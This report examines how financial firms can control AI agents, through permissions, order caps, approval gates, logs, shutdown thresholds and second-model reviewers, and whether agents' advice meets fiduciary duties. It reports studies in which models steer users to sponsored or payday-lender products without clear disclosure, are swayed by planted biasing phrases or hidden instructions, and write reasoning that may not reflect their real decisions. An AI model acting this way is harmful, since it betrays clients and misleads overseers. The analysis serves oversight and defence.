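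The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published for consultation on 10 June 2026, recommends least privilege, which means giving agents and any sub-agents only the access their tasks require. It also suggests giving each agent its own identity and adjusting permissions as circumstances change. A wealth manager could give an agent access to only one client's file and end that access when the task ends, so that the agent could not apply another client's retirement date by mistake.

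Permissions don't prevent mistakes an agent makes with access it needs. An agent that may read phone notes and sell funds can misread a note and sell too much. Very tight permissions can even cause errors. If the firm hides phone notes to protect privacy, the agent won't learn that the client is retiring.

Permissions also go out of date. The final version of the FSB's report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), warns that agents' capabilities can change when they get new tools or prompts. An agent that could only read client files can leak them once someone connects it to email. The barriers are also software and can have vulnerabilities, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

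### Hard limits and the trading rules

Suppose the retiring client's portfolio is worth £400,000, so she holds £260,000 in shares, and the right response is to sell a fifth of them, or £52,000. The firm might let the agent sell no more than £60,000 for any client and place no more than 500 orders a day. Separate software compares each order with these limits and rejects any that exceed them. The firm can then calculate the most it could lose in a day without knowing how often the agent is wrong:

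worst daily loss = orders allowed × maximum order value × largest loss per pound traded

If reversing a wrong trade costs at most 1% of its value, the worst day costs 500 × £60,000 × 1% = £300,000. The 1% is the weak part of this estimate, because prices can move much further before anyone notices a mistake. The limits also have to apply to totals, because an agent that cannot place one order for £100,000 might reasonably place two for £50,000 each to finish its task.

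Regulators have required controls like these in electronic trading for more than a decade. The US market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, dates from 2010 and applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. Before an order reaches the market, the broker's systems must block it if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has a price or size that looks wrong, or appears to duplicate another order. The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks, with narrow exceptions, so that customers cannot loosen them, and must review them every year. Knight Capital broke the market access rule in 2012.

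The EU regulates trading algorithms as well as the orders they place. Under a 2017 regulation that supplements MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, investment firms must test trading algorithms before using them and introduce them within set limits. They must cap the value and volume of orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. After an algorithm has repeated a strategy a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated employee turns it back on. Firms must monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem, and be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once.

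Most of these controls have an equivalent for the portfolio agent, but each one leaves a gap.

| Trading control | Version for the portfolio agent | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value (US and EU) | No sale above £60,000 | A £52,000 sale for a client who is not retiring |
| Block on duplicate orders (US) | No second sale for the same client that day | One wrong sale for each of 900 clients |
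| Pause after repeated use (EU) | Stop after 40 uses of a new instruction until an adviser restarts it | A fault that happens not to affect the first 40 clients |
| Real-time alerts (EU) | Alert when sales exceed the usual number | Sales the agent should have made and did not |
| Cancelling all open orders (EU) | Cancel every order still waiting | Sales that have already gone through |

The precedent is also weaker where agents buy services from one another. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, observes that a trading algorithm usually sits inside one institution with its own risk controls, and that brokers, exchanges or clearing members stand between the algorithm and its counterparty. An agent may buy data from one service, request analysis from another and pay a third to execute the trade. An order cap applies only to the last step, so a trade based on a faulty forecast the agent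 bought could still be within the cap.

### Why nobody can write a cap on unsuitable advice

A programmer can cap order size with one line of code that rejects any order whose price times quantity exceeds a limit. Both numbers are available before the order leaves the firm, and the result doesn't depend on the client.

Whether a £52,000 sale is suitable depends on when the client will retire, what other income she will have, what she owes, how much tax the sale would trigger and how she would cope with a fall in the market. A sale that suits her could be wrong for another client with an identical portfolio. Some of these facts may have come up only in conversation, and two competent advisers who know them all may still disagree.

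The firm can write an approximate rule, for example that nobody within two years of retirement may hold more than half their money in shares. That rule would wrongly block a client whose guaranteed pension covers all her spending and who wants to leave the shares to her children, but would wrongly pass a client with 45% in shares who needs all her money for a house next spring. The rule also needs a retirement date, and the software cannot detect a wrong date if the agent supplied it.

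Approximate rules work better for deciding when to ask an adviser about an order than for deciding when to refuse it. If a rule only prompts a question, the firm can set it strictly, because a false alarm takes a few minutes of an adviser's time but doesn't block the client's trade.

### Approval before an action that cannot be undone

The software can prepare some actions in full and wait for a person to approve them. On the portfolio agent's list, these might include transferring a guaranteed pension, withdrawing pension savings, and any sale that creates a large tax bill. If 80 of the firm's 4,000 daily recommendations involve one of these, one reviewer can spend six minutes on each in an eight-hour day.

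The FSB draft suggests that one or two people approve transactions above a certain value, especially when they involve customers' money. In the final version, published on 15 October 2026, the FSB tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. A payment system that holds every withdrawal above £10,000 applies such a trigger without relying on the agent's judgement. If the agent decides whether a withdrawal is risky enough to mention, the control depends on the same judgement that may be wrong.

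Approval has all the weaknesses of human review, including that people can quickly click past warnings, as Citigroup's trader did with hundreds of them. The FSB recommends investigating when staff approve everything without changes, or override an agent so often that it seems to be pursuing the wrong goal. Approval also fails to catch small actions that do harm only in total, such as applying an unsuitable retirement age to 900 files.

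### Logs and automatic shutdown

An action log records what an agent read, which tools it used, what it decided and what happened next. The FSB would also include the agent's reasoning at each decision and its own interpretation of success. A log doesn't prevent errors by itself, but it makes them much faster to correct. If an adviser discovers that the agent misread a phone note, for example, a firm with a good log can list every client whose retirement date came from a phone note that month and check those files first. Software can also search the log for warning signs, such as a portfolio agent opening the records of clients it has no task for.

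The agent's written reasoning in the log is text the model produced, and it may not describe what led to the decision. Records from the database and the trading system are firmer evidence, provided the agent cannot edit them. Neither shows an action the agent should have taken but did not, unless the firm compares the log with a list of clients due for a review.

Automatic shutdown uses the same data to stop the agents when something looks abnormal. Suppose the agents normally recommend selling shares for 400 of 4,000 clients a day. If the cases are independent, the standard deviation is about 19, so a firm that stops the agents at 460 would rarely stop them by chance. If a faulty instruction then adds a wrong sale for one client in 20, the total would reach 600 by the end of an eight-hour day. It would pass 460 after about six hours and roughly 150 wrong sales.

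A smaller fault could do more damage because it would take longer to trigger the shutdown. If the instruction adds a wrong sale for one client in 100, the daily average rises only to 440, and the total passes the threshold of 460 on about one day in six. By the time the shutdown triggers, the agents will have made about 250 wrong sales on average. A lower threshold would catch this fault sooner but would more often stop agents that are working correctly. A sharp fall in the market could also trigger a shutdown, because many clients might have good reason to change their portfolios on the same day.

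Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also do harm. If the agent has sold the client's shares but not yet bought bonds for her, a shutdown leaves her in cash. The FSB describes a range of options between a complete stop and a gradual handover to people, and a firm has to choose among them for each type of task.

Longer tasks make this harder, because an agent that has worked for five hours may leave dozens of unfinished steps for somebody to sort out. According to The Asian Banker, JPMorgan's chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, has spoken of plans for agents that run for hours without supervision in 2026, though he said security concerns still made longer-running agents unsuitable for corporate use.

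### A second model as reviewer

Unlike an order cap, a second AI model can read the phone note, the file and the rationale, and flag a sale that doesn't fit the client. It is the only software control that addresses suitability directly, and it can check all 4,000 recommendations. But it can also be wrong for the same reasons as the agent.

Suppose the agent checks its own drafts and misses 30% of the errors in them, and the second model would also miss 30% of those errors. If *m* is the share that each misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is

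*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

If the misses are independent, *r* is zero and 9% of errors get past both models. With a correlation of 0.5, the share is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%. If the models always miss the same errors, it is 30% and the second model adds nothing. An independent reviewer would catch 70% of the errors the agent missed, but one with a correlation of 0.5 would catch only 35%.

Some correlation between the two models' errors is almost inevitable. A note that the client is "thinking of stopping work next summer" is hard for any model to interpret. The models may also have learned from similar text, and the firm may give both the same mistaken instruction. Kim and colleagues measured how often models share wrong answers and found that, when one model judges another, shared errors can make the judged model look more accurate than it is. Neither their study nor the newer work on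 forecasting errors gives a value of *r* for reviewing investment advice.

A wealth manager could measure how often the agent and the reviewer miss the same errors by planting 200 known errors in old files. If each misses 60, about 18 errors would get past both when their misses are independent, and about 39 when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

A reviewer that misses different errors from the agent may help more than a more accurate one. Suppose the agent misses 30% of errors and a crude check misses 60%, independently of the agent. Together they would miss 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, slightly less than the agent and the more capable model with correlated misses. Similarly, the FSB considers comparing outputs most helpful when the alternative output comes from different data or methods.

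For the retiring client, the firm could give the second model the original phone note without the agent's rationale and ask it only for the date she plans to stop working. Ordinary code could then compare that date with the agent's. This wouldn't protect against a fraudster who had hidden instructions in a document that both models read.

False alarms add to the work of human reviewers. Suppose the second model flags 5% of the 3,980 correct recommendations the agents submit each day, or 199. If it is independent of the agents, it would also catch 14 of the 20 wrong ones that remain after the agents check their own work, making 213 flags. At six minutes each, these would take about 21 hours to check, so three people could do work that would otherwise take 50. If they recognised 70% of the flagged errors, they would stop about ten a day, compared with 14 when people check everything.

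That is a good result for so few people, and it is the main argument for using AI to supervise AI. But the result is sensitive to the correlation. If the correlation were 0.5, the second model would catch seven errors instead of 14, and the reviewers would stop about five. Only about one flag in 30 would point to a real error, and staff who find that most flags are wrong may stop reading them carefully.

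The FSB expects that firms will use more AI for monitoring as they deploy more systems, and accepts that AI may sometimes do most of the monitoring. Even then, the draft leaves ultimate accountability with firms and individuals.

### What the new guidance asks of firms

The FSB's draft contains 12 practices. Four cover firm-wide governance, including the board's strategy and clear responsibilities. Six cover the life cycle of an AI system, from an initial assessment of how much harm it could do, through data and testing, to human oversight. The last two cover cyber risks and outside suppliers. The FSB describes the practices as a menu, not an international standard, to be adapted to the size of the firm and the importance of the task. In its press release, the FSB (2026) said it had not developed them to address recent risks from the most advanced models, though some would help.

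In the draft, the FSB also describes testing agents as still an active area of research, because a tester has to judge whether the agent's actions were appropriate as well as whether it reached its goal. For example, an agent might raise a client's expected income by the right amount, but do it by giving up her guaranteed pension.

In its response to the consultation, the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), an industry body, welcomed the draft but did not want its practices and case studies to become prescriptive. That argument is reasonable for details such as the value at which a payment needs two signatures, since the right figure differs between a pension manager and a payments company. It is less convincing for restricted permissions and a way to stop the agent, because every firm needs these if its agent can take actions.

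CNA reports that the FSB strengthened its recommendations on agents in the final version, citing feedback on the draft and firms' growing interest in the technology, and described more intensive human oversight as critical for higher-risk uses. The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. Comparing agents to employees is useful for giving each one an identity and a responsible manager, but misleading if a firm assumes that an agent will hesitate over an odd request, as an experienced clerk might.

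US banking regulators have left agents out of their main guidance on models. On 17 April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on *model risk*, the risk of loss from wrong or misused models. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, places generative and agentic AI outside the guidance's scope because they are novel and changing rapidly. The guidance covers complex quantitative methods that turn data into numerical estimates. A conventional formula that estimates the risk of the client's portfolio would therefore probably be in scope, but the agent that reads her phone note, runs the formula and decides to sell would not.

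The guidance has limited force even where it applies. The OCC states that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for departing from it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, a threshold that also appears in *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer.

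Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell point out that the exclusion does not exempt agents from general risk-management and governance expectations for banks. One American Banker article criticizes the agencies for leaving it to bankers to sort out the risks of agents, while another replies that the technology is moving too fast for any fixed framework. Both can be right, because banks must still control their agents but have no agreed example of an adequate agent test. The agencies said in April that they planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents, but such a request would not itself set a standard.

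The UK has chosen to publish examples of good and poor practice instead of new rules. In June 2026 Alex Smith, the FCA's head of cross-cutting policy and strategy, said the regulator was talking to firms about governance, model testing, customer outcomes and explainability, and would publish the examples later in the year (FOW, 2026). It did so on 19 October. Examples suit a fast-changing technology because the regulator can replace them quickly. They are less useful to a firm that wants to know whether checking 2% of its agent's work is enough, because an example describes what another firm did with different clients and a different agent.

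### Relying on the supplier's word

A firm that buys an agent usually cannot inspect the model inside it. Suppliers offer documents instead, and most UK firms that use highly material systems from suppliers rely on these assurances and on contract terms. One such document, the *model card*, describes a model's intended uses, data and known limitations. An independent auditor can also certify that a supplier meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

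The FSB notes that these tools are generally not tailored to finance. A model card may describe how a supplier built an agent but not how a bank can connect it safely to its own systems. The certificate covers how the supplier governs its AI, so a wealth manager cannot use it to find out how often the agent misreads retirement dates.

A wealth manager might buy its portfolio agent from one company and a reviewing tool from another, then find that both run on the same underlying model. The products would look independent in the contracts, but they could tend to miss the same problems. The firm needs to ask each supplier which model it uses and require notice when that changes. According to the FSB, some large banks monitor suppliers' release notes for new AI features that the banks have not approved.

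If a supplier will not provide enough information, the FSB suggests that the firm test the product more before using it, start with low-risk tasks, require stricter approvals and monitor the product more closely. It also mentions warranties and indemnities, in which the supplier promises certain qualities or agrees to cover certain losses. These can compensate the firm once a mistake has been found, but they do not help detect it. If no combination of controls brings the risk within the firm's limits, the only remaining option is not to use the product.

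### Whether the firm can afford to stop

Every shutdown control depends on the firm being able to manage for a while without the agent. The FSB recommends exit plans for important systems. These plans may include another supplier or the ability to provide the service manually. Both become harder to maintain as agents take over the work.

Suppose the wealth manager's agents make 4,000 recommendations a day and it has kept enough advisers to prepare 40. If the agents were shut down for five days, 19,800 cases would be waiting at the end. If only 1% of cases were urgent, such as those of clients retiring that month, the advisers could barely keep up with those. But somebody would have to identify the urgent cases without the agents, and the advisers would have no time for anything else.

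A firm in this position may leave a faulty agent running even though its off-switch works. Suppose the fault costs clients £10,000 a day. If trained staff can take over, and a shutdown costs £3,000 a day, stopping the agent is cheaper. If those staff have left and a shutdown costs £30,000 a day in missed trades and late payments, leaving it running looks cheaper, at least until the fault gets worse.

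A spare agent from another supplier would reduce the cost of stopping, but the firm would first have to put it through the same 600 clean checks for each type of task, and repeat them after a major update. The spare would also be a poor substitute if the fault lay in the firm's instructions or client records, because it would use the same ones.

Keeping people able to do the work costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. The firm could reduce that cost by switching off the agents only for the faulty type of task, so that advisers take over pension cases while agents continue routine rebalancing. It could also hold a quarterly drill in which advisers handle a day's urgent cases without the agents. If they finish 25 cases instead of the planned 40, the firm can train more advisers or delegate less before a real fault occurs.

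## Can an agent's work satisfy a duty owed to a client?

The law places duties on firms and people, not on AI agents, so a wealth manager that uses an agent still owes its clients the same care and loyalty as before. The main rules on investment advice require the firm to know a client's circumstances, have good grounds for its advice and deal openly with its own conflicts of interest, but none states that a person must read the client's file. A firm can fail to meet any of these requirements even if its agent stays within every limit on access and order size.

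### What the rules require

In US law an investment adviser is a *fiduciary*, someone who must act with care and loyalty in another person's interest. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) explains what this means under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The duty of care mainly requires an adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, seek the best overall terms for trades when it chooses the broker, and monitor the account as often as the agreed service requires. The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. A contract can narrow the service, for example to a single financial plan, but it cannot waive the fiduciary duty. The interpretation also covers automated advisers. Simple negligence can be enough for a breach, so a firm could be in breach even though its software has no intent.

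US brokers follow a separate rule from the same year, Regulation Best Interest. A broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation, but generally has no duty to monitor the account afterwards.

In the EU, MiFID II requires a firm to find out enough about a client's knowledge, finances and objectives to recommend something suitable. If the firm cannot get that information, it may not make a recommendation. Under the detailed rules, using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility for assessing suitability.

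UK firms must follow similar suitability rules. Since July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty has also required them to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith, avoiding foreseeable harm and helping customers pursue their financial objectives. The duty covers prices, product design and customer service as well as advice, but it does not by itself make a firm a fiduciary. Mills considers this framework sound for AI. The firms that responded to his review did not ask him to change it, but they wanted to know how to apply it.

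### Knowing the client

The SEC expects an adviser to make a reasonable inquiry into a retail client's finances, experience and goals, and to make a new one when circumstances change, such as when the client retires. An agent that reads every note on the day it arrives could do this better than an adviser who opens the file once a year, but it also has to weigh each fact properly.

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, described 1,000 invented clients to four OpenAI models and asked for portfolios built from 20 products. They then fitted statistical models that predicted each allocation from the client's characteristics. If *s*₁ is the share of predictive weight on the first characteristic, *s*₂ the share on the second, and so on, their measure is

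concentration = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

This score equals 1 if one characteristic decides everything and 1/*k* if all *k* characteristics count equally. For shares, the older model GPT-4o scored 0.78, about what it would score if one characteristic carried 88% of the weight. In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance carried between 57% and 88% of the weight, and income carried little. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly.

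A retiring client who ticked "high risk" ten years ago might therefore get a portfolio that fits that answer better than it fits her needs in retirement. Ross and Lo argue that suitable advice should not depend so heavily on one answer, but they did not judge whether any portfolio was right.

That answer is also unreliable. In a panel of 3,712 US households, 41% gave a different answer to the same four-option question two years later. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models the profiles of 800 of these households twice, changing only this answer. For households that had changed their answer, the recommended share of stocks moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model, which would be £96,000 to £140,000 of the client's £400,000 portfolio. Repeating an identical prompt moved the advice by about four points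 at most, so randomness in the models explains little of the change.

Some movement is right, since people's attitudes do change. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used the correlation between the two answers (ρ = 0.47) and the share of the variation that facts such as age and wealth already predict (*R*² = 0.21):

weight on the answer = (ρ − *R*²) ÷ (1 − *R*²) = 0.26 ÷ 0.79 ≈ 0.33

When a client moves one level on the scale, an adviser should therefore revise its estimate of her real attitude by only about a third of a level. This discount would make the models' swings an estimated 2.4 to 3.3 times smaller. The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two surveys and may have made some people more cautious. But a separate group who answered twice in six months, with no crisis in between, produced swings at least as large.

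In a scripted test, a clarifying question cut the average swing from 33.5 points to 1.9 when the client corrected her answer, and the models still responded when she confirmed a real change. Simply warning the models that the answer was unreliable had the side effect of putting clients who wanted no risk at all into 22% stocks instead of 4%. An agent can easily ask a second question, so a firm that skips it would struggle to call its inquiry reasonable.

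Bakshi and colleagues cite earlier research in which human advisers often gave similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. They do not claim that human advisers know their clients better, and the evidence above does not show it.

### A reasonable basis when nobody has read the file

An adviser must reasonably believe that its advice is in the client's best interest. It must also investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. If an agent changes a client's portfolio and no person opens the file, nobody at the firm has a belief about that client.

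The firm can reply that it has a reasonable belief about its method. Automated advisers have worked this way for more than a decade, and the SEC holds them to the fiduciary duty without requiring a person to read each file. That precedent suggests a firm can justify advice by the process behind it. But a typical automated adviser matches answers from a fixed questionnaire to a limited set of portfolios, so compliance staff can examine the possible results in advance. They cannot do that for an agent that reads phone notes, so they have to rely on tests of how it handled other files.

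Such tests support a belief about a group of clients. If 600 checks of pension files found no errors, the wealth manager would have grounds to believe that fewer than 0.5% of similar files go wrong, which may be better evidence than it has about most of its human advisers. This evidence is much weaker for a client whose file contains two different retirement dates, because the firm then has a specific reason to doubt the recommendation. For its belief to remain reasonable, the firm needs the agent to stop when it finds such a conflict and ask the client or an adviser. The SEC's interpretation doesn't specify an error rate below which a belief counts as reasonable.

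An agent may also increase what a firm is considered to know. The duty to update a client's profile depends partly on whether the adviser is aware of events that make the profile outdated. If an agent processed a note about a client's retirement and did nothing, the client's lawyer could argue that the firm knew about the retirement. The firm might answer that no employee who gives advice had seen the note, but that defense is weak if the firm relies on the agent's reading to justify its other advice.

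Agents could improve monitoring more than any other part of the duty of care. A firm that charges a continuing fee based on portfolio size has a relatively extensive duty to monitor, and an agent could check every account daily instead of once a year. Firms may agree with clients to monitor less often, but the SEC treats the frequency as a material fact that firms must disclose. Betterment failed to disclose it when it stopped checking daily.

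### Lawyers and auditors

Lawyers have a more personal duty. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most US states follow in some form, a lawyer must be competent and keep up with the benefits and risks of relevant technology. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case that Knowledge at Wharton recounts as a cautionary tale, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research and the resulting filing contained invented citations and quotations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 in 2023. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but faulted the lawyers for not checking the cases and for standing by them after the court questioned them. A lawyer who signs a filing vouches for it, so a law firm could not defend an invented case by pointing to its agent's low average error rate.

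Confidentiality limits what an agent may read and remember. The bar association advised in 2024 that lawyers need a client's informed consent before entering the client's confidential information into a tool that learns from what users enter, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough. An agent that works for hundreds of clients and keeps notes between tasks could also use one client's negotiating limit when it drafts a contract for the other side. Separating both the agent's access and its memory by client would prevent this.

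Auditors owe their duty mainly to the investors and lenders who rely on a company's accounts, although the company pays the fee. Auditing standards require *professional scepticism*, which means a questioning mind and critical assessment of evidence. An agent can check every invoice, not just a sample, against the ledger, but that doesn't help if it accepts a forged invoice as genuine. In Mercor's accounting test, one agent treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission, which a sceptical auditor would not have done. Audit firms could plant forged or contradictory documents to measure how often an agent flags them, but the partner who signs the audit opinion must still judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

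### How a conflict gets into software

Under the duty of loyalty, an adviser must eliminate or fully disclose any conflict that might incline it, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that is not disinterested. That wording fits software well because it does not require proof of a motive. Disclosure must be specific enough for the client to understand the conflict and decide whether to accept it. Saying that the firm "may" have a conflict is inadequate if it already has one. Even the client's informed consent does not satisfy the adviser's separate duty to act in the client's best interest.

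Charles Schwab's automated portfolios are the best-known case of a conflict in an advisory product's design. In June 2022, three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle SEC charges, without admitting or denying them. The service charged no advisory fee but kept between 6% and about 29% of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a higher interest rate than it paid the clients. From 2015 to 2018, Schwab told clients that a disciplined method of building portfolios determined the amount of cash, although its own data showed that, under most market conditions, the cash would leave them with less money for the same risk.

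Suppose a client has $100,000 in such a service, with 10% in cash. If the bank earns 3% on the cash and pays her 0.5%, it makes $250 a year. If her other investments return 6%, the cash costs her $550 a year in lost returns.

Every portfolio held the cash that Schwab had planned, so a supervisor looking for faulty trades would have found nothing wrong. The same check would miss an agent following an instruction that serves the firm's own interests. Investigators could read Schwab's cash percentages because they were fixed numbers, but an agent's preference might show up only as a pattern across many clients.

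A conflict can start with the agent's objective. Suppose the wealth manager charges 1% a year and tells its agent to give good advice and keep clients' money with the firm. If the retiring client asks whether to use £100,000 of her portfolio to pay off her mortgage, advising her to do it would cost the firm £1,000 a year in fees. The agent can easily find respectable reasons to advise against it.

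*Loyalty Capture* (2026) tests how models treat an executive's personal interest in a business decision. In one trial, a model calculated that ending a research programme would save $75,000 and raise operating income from $9.77 million to just above $9.8 million, the target for the chief executive's $250,000 bonus. The model also considered the long-term cost, so this trial alone does not show that it favoured the executive. But the paper finds that models can openly present the bonus as a business reason in their recommendations. A reader would see the conflict, even though the model had treated the bonus as a benefit rather than an interest to set aside.

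Training can also create a conflict of interest. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) argues that developers train models to give answers people like, and that training rewards confident, specific answers more than admissions of ignorance. An agent may therefore tell a client that she can afford to retire early because that is what she hopes to hear.

The list of products can bias advice even when the agent reasons perfectly. If the wealth manager offers only its own bond funds, the agent will pick the most suitable one and never mention a cheaper fund from another company. A fund company could also try to influence the agent through the descriptions of its products. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that biasing phrases attached to inferior options could sway even capable models, though it tested academic, shopping and recruitment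 tasks rather than financial ones.

### Experiments on paid placement

The clearest evidence of steering comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 23 models as travel-booking assistants for a website with sponsors. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with ten openly available models and two older OpenAI models, running each test 100 times per model. The ten open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average, and the two OpenAI models did so 53.0% of the time. In another test, the customer had already chosen the cheaper flight. When the open models brought up the sponsored flight anyway, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly in 72% of cases on average. An investment adviser whose agent behaved like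 this could breach both parts of the loyalty rule, by favouring the sponsor and by failing to disclose the sponsorship clearly.

When a short request for a neutral comparison table came before the recommendation, the sponsored share fell to 1.0% for the ten models and to zero for the two OpenAI models. A wealth manager could build this step into its agent so that clients wouldn't have to ask for the table.

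The results were worse for a user in financial distress. When instructed to promote payday lenders, the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 trials and the other models in 958 of 1,000. These counts come from a simple search for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan". Maier and colleagues do not see better-informed users or price-comparison sites as a remedy, which leaves safety training by the developers.

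These figures show that many models will follow an operator's commercial instructions against a user's interest. They can't be used to predict how often an adviser's agent would favour a sponsored fund, because most of the models are small or old, the products were flights and loans, and the instructions included information about the sponsors.

Maier and colleagues also found that such tests are easy to get wrong. In their first attempt, the sponsored share came out at 4.7% because the model grading the answers ran out of space and labeled every case unclear. A firm that made this mistake would have concluded its agent was almost unbiased.

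The supplier's model may have preferences that the wealth manager did not choose. *Your AI, Not Your View* (2025) found that models have their own investment preferences, such as for technology companies, which can override the theme a firm has selected. Agents also favour some sources of information over others, according to *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026). Such a preference is a failure of care if it leads to unsuitable advice. It becomes a conflict of interest if somebody profits from it, for example if the supplier sells advertising to fund companies. This is a realistic possibility for consumer products, since OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, but that test is not evidence that any supplier sells influence over advisers' agents.

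A firm can look for all these biases by rerunning old files with one thing changed.

| Where the bias enters | Possible effect on the retiring client | What the firm could change in a test |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Advice against paying off her mortgage | Remove the instruction to keep assets with the firm |
| Product list | An expensive in-house bond fund | Add cheaper funds from other companies |
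| Paid placement | A fund whose provider pays the firm | Swap the payments between two similar funds |
| Supplier's model | Too many technology shares | Hide company names, or use another supplier's model |

### Whether disclosure is enough

Schwab's case was about what it had failed to tell clients. In July 2023 the SEC proposed a stricter rule on *predictive data analytics*, its term for technology that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Brokers and advisers would have had to check whether such technology put the firm's interests ahead of investors', and to eliminate any such conflict or neutralise its effect, even if they had disclosed it and investors had consented.

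The SEC argued for the rule on the grounds that software can spread a conflict to many investors very quickly, in ways that disclosure may not make clear to them. Industry critics replied that the definition was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet and that existing duties already covered conflicts. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, after a change of leadership. The fiduciary duty and Regulation Best Interest still apply, so firms may continue to rely on disclosure for many conflicts.

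A firm can disclose only the conflicts it knows about. Schwab knew how its bank made money from the cash, but a wealth manager may not know that its supplier's model is biased towards certain funds. The withdrawn rule would have had the same difficulty, because a firm cannot neutralise a bias it has not found. Both approaches therefore depend on testing, but only the withdrawn rule would have required firms to remove any bias they found.

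### Chatbots outside the perimeter

Many people now ask a general-purpose chatbot instead of an adviser. *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026) cites a TD Bank finding that the share of Americans who use AI to help manage their personal finances rose from 10% to 55% in a year. According to Mills, about 26% of UK adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice.

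These tools mostly operate outside the *regulatory perimeter*, the legal line between activities that need authorisation and those that do not. In the UK a business broadly needs authorisation to advise people on buying or selling a particular investment, but not to explain how bond funds work. Since April 2026 authorised firms have also been able to offer "targeted support", suggesting products to groups of customers in similar circumstances without a full individual assessment. US law covers those in the business of advising others about securities for compensation, but excludes publishers of general, impersonal advice.

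A chatbot can move from explaining to recommending within a conversation. It might explain what a bond is and then, after the user says she is 61 and about to retire, tell her how much of her portfolio to sell. Mills warns that rules based on activities could leave general-purpose tools shaping financial decisions without clear oversight. A disclaimer that the answer is not advice may affect the legal position, but it does little to change how people use the answer.

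MIT finance professor Andrew Lo, who wrote the study of invented clients with Ross, thinks AI already has the necessary financial expertise but lacks a fiduciary duty and the ability to suffer for its mistakes as a human adviser can. He argues that without personal liability, the principle of putting clients first has "no teeth", according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that if a model trades ahead of its users, it "will not go to prison".

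Lo's argument is strong for a chatbot whose provider accepts no duty to its users, but weaker for an agent run by an authorised firm, because the firm and its managers can still face penalties. Human advisers do not always owe a fiduciary duty either. In the US, it depends on whether the adviser is a registered investment adviser, a stockbroker or an insurance agent, according to IBTimes UK.

Defenders of chatbots reply that most people would otherwise get no advice, since only 9% of UK consumers use traditional advice. Mills estimates that £300 billion of savings is in low-interest accounts.

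Research on the quality of chatbot advice gives this reply some support. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US adults to write requests for help with saving and investing, sent the requests to GPT-5.2, and simulated what would happen to people who followed the answers throughout their lives. Nearly all the simulated savers had more than $10,000 by the age of 30, whereas many of the real respondents had saved little at any age. Most would also have moved closer to economists' standard advice, holding broad share funds instead of individual stocks or crypto and fewer shares as they grew older.

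The advice was weaker on details. It relied on round numbers, let portfolios drift as prices changed and told people to cut their spending sharply after losing a job even when they had enough savings. It also recommended larger holdings of shares to men than to women. About a third of that gap remained when the requests were identical except for a label such as "I am a man". The rest came from differences in what men and women wrote.

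The simulation assumes that people follow the advice every year and that nobody has paid to influence it. Its results support using chatbots for basic decisions, such as building up savings or spreading investments, when the alternative is no advice. The payday lender results give more reason for caution about advice for people in debt, which is one of the areas where UK consumers most want AI to help. A duty of loyalty on the provider would matter most to users in debt, who are currently owed none.

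### A supervised system or a person's judgement

*Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) argues that firms can design AI advisers to meet a fiduciary duty. In principle, software doesn't need a commission. Under the paper's proposal, an adviser would need a dialogue that clarifies the client's goals, provider incentives that match the client's interests, and fair treatment of different clients. It would also need a logged justification for each recommendation and monitoring of how clients fare over the long term. These requirements correspond closely to the duties of care and loyalty, and a firm could test for most of them.

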